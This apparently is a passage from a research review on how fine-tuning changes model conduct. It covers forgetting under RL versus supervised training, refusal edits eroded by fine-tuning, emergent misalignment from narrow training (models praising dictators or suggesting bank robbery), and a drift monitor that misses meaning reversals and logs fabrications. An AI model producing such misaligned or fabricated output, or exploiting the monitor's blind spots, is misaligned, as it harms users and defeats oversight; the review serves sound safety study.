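Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40 per cent of the time and in style B 10 per cent, and gets it wrong the other 50 per cent. Rewarding any correct answer can turn this into 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new answers from the old ones is then 1 bit. Supervised training on solutions written only in style B instead pushes the model towards 100 per cent B, a divergence of 3.3 bits. Both models now always answer correctly, but the supervised one has changed more.

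Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its other skills a model forgets. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in language models. For the image network, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from which answers the model learns to give, and a designer could also get it through supervised training on carefully chosen examples.

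*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in simulations with simple distributions. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting when the original model's answers formed several clusters, which the paper considers more like a language model, but it could cause more when they formed a single cluster. One might expect it to cause more forgetting in general, because it tends to concentrate a model on some of the good answers, while supervised fine-tuning spreads the model across all the answers in the data.

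Some of the gap in the July study may come from its training settings. The supervised runs used a learning rate two to four times as high as the reinforcement learning runs and took more than twice as many steps. The reinforcement learning runs also included a small penalty for diverging from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty and still found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But they measured lost skills, not changes in concepts such as corrigibility.

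### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

A designer can change a behaviour by editing a model's weights along the direction that controls it, but further training can undo much of the change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, August 2026) tested how long such edits last. The researchers edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reducing or eliminating the weights' output along the refusal direction. On average, this cut refusals of a set of harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instruction data, in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals rose to 61 per cent, and the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect.

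Fine-tuning had not reversed the edit, although that would be the natural explanation. In these runs, the weights regained only about 1 per cent of the strength they had lost along the refusal direction. Across all the experiments, training changed the weights almost three times as much along the edited direction as along a random one. But the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to the pattern that the edit had altered, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07.

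Glass and colleagues suspect that the models refused through some other mechanism, perhaps an existing one. They didn't identify the mechanism or test whether refusal still depended on the old direction.

They also made the models' answers shorter by strengthening a direction for brevity. The average answer fell from 108 to 61 tokens, then rose only to 69 after supervised fine-tuning on data that did little to discourage brevity. This fits their view that an edit lasts longer when the training data don't oppose it, though they didn't test this by varying the amount of opposing data. Results varied widely between models, and in one, SOLAR, fine-tuning erased the whole effect of both edits. In separate runs that used reinforcement learning from human feedback, both edits kept almost all of their effect, but those runs used different data and settings, so the training method may not be the reason.

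The return of refusals was a good outcome, but a harmful tendency edited out in the same way could also return. A designer who checked only that the edit was still in the weights would find it almost intact and could miss the change, because holding one direction fixed does not necessarily keep the model's behaviour fixed.

### Narrow training that changed broad conduct

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour in many areas that results from fine-tuning on one narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.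 Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its flaws.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, so reinforcement learning preserves a model's conduct only if the reward is sound.

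The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after the harmful fine-tuning and tested each one by adding it to the original model's internal states. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective represented a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the insecure-code model, fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the bad behaviour. This quick recovery suggests that the model still had what it needed to behave well.

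Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

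Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in its internal states were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he added these shared differences, the "persona subspace", to the original model's states, misaligned answers rose to 45.4 per cent, while a random addition of the same size had no effect.

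Other researchers had already used the same idea to build persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activation space that represent character traits. They find the direction for evil, for example, by comparing the model's states when it is instructed to be evil and when it is instructed to be kind. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the claim that the model switches to a general evil persona in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question lay from the harmful training examples in the original model's activation space. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

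Li and colleagues also found no single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those produced by medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The choice of direction therefore affects repairs. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the figure to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced its effect by about half.

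The two accounts may be compatible. Fine-tuning could draw on a persona the model already represents, while a question's similarity to the training examples determines whether it brings that persona out. But the internal evidence is unsettled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why misaligned models at first seemed to recover almost immediately. When lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the change.

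None of these studies tested whether the model's concept of harm still covered the same things. When asked for quick ways to make money, one fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank. It may still have represented bank robbery as harmful, since a model needs some grasp of harm to play a villain well.

### What it costs to limit drift

A simple constraint is to penalise a model when its predictions differ from the original model's. Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two of their models. At the strongest setting, the average change in behaviour fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points, and the number of shifted comparisons fell from 32 to 13 out of 112. Refusal also regained some of its separation in one model. However, the penalty undid improvements as well as damage, and it would not have helped the carer AI, whose predictions never changed.

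Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, constrain the internal states instead. They found that the refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning, and they identify this drift as one cause of lost safety. They add a training penalty that regulates how strongly each example's internal state points along the refusal direction. This is closer to what the carer AI needed because it ties the encoding to a fixed readout. The penalty reduced the drift and the safety risks, but its basic form also limited the model's overall performance. Training against a readout can also move the concept away from it, as Nadaf's review of earlier penalties shows.

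Nadaf tried a stricter constraint on his Qwen model, removing the persona subspace from its internal states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice so that training couldn't use it. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. However, the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf can't tell whether the constraint removed something specific to misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all, which a model would need to help a novelist.

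The constraint's effect depended on its timing and place. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by about a third. When he kept the weight updates out of the subspace during training but did not constrain the internal states, the misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, against 26.7 per cent with no constraint. All of these results come from one model, so a designer would have to repeat the tests on her own model.

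### Monitoring a system that revises its own work

An AI that improves itself may go through many rounds of change without anyone checking each one. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a monitor for this case. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. Each cycle turned feedback on the last answer into a new prompt and left the weights unchanged, so the experiment did not test further training.

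The monitor compares the current answer with the first one and calculates a Goal Drift Index:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how much one aspect of the answers has changed, and the researchers chose the weights using a few trial tasks. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks every constraint, including the rules against invented facts, or if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

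| Kind of task | Improvement in quality | Average index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the broken constraints involved fabrication. The first revisions raised quality with little drift, but by the second or third cycle each gain came with noticeably more drift.

These results don't show that the monitor prevented anything, because Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without it. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another. The index is a doubtful measure of goals. It counts correcting a wrong answer as drift, but adding "not" to a long piece of medical advice could reverse its meaning and barely change the index. The researchers acknowledge that measuring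 distance from the original model may not reveal misalignment that model already had.

In an earlier research agenda, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler describe a risk closer to referent drift. They worry that a model trained repeatedly on text it has selected or rewritten will come to use words differently from people. A small bias could grow this way. If a model rates favourable texts about some group as implausible and deletes them, the next model learns from more hostile data and may delete still more. The agenda also cites a case in which reinforcement learning on maths made a model's final answers more accurate but its written reasoning less accurate, so the reasoning became a worse guide to how the model reached its answers.

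One proposed remedy is to keep mixing older data into the training. In one experiment, replaying just 1 per cent of the earlier data preserved almost all of a model's performance on its old tasks. But a model could keep performing well on those tasks while its concept of "harm" changed in cases they never included.
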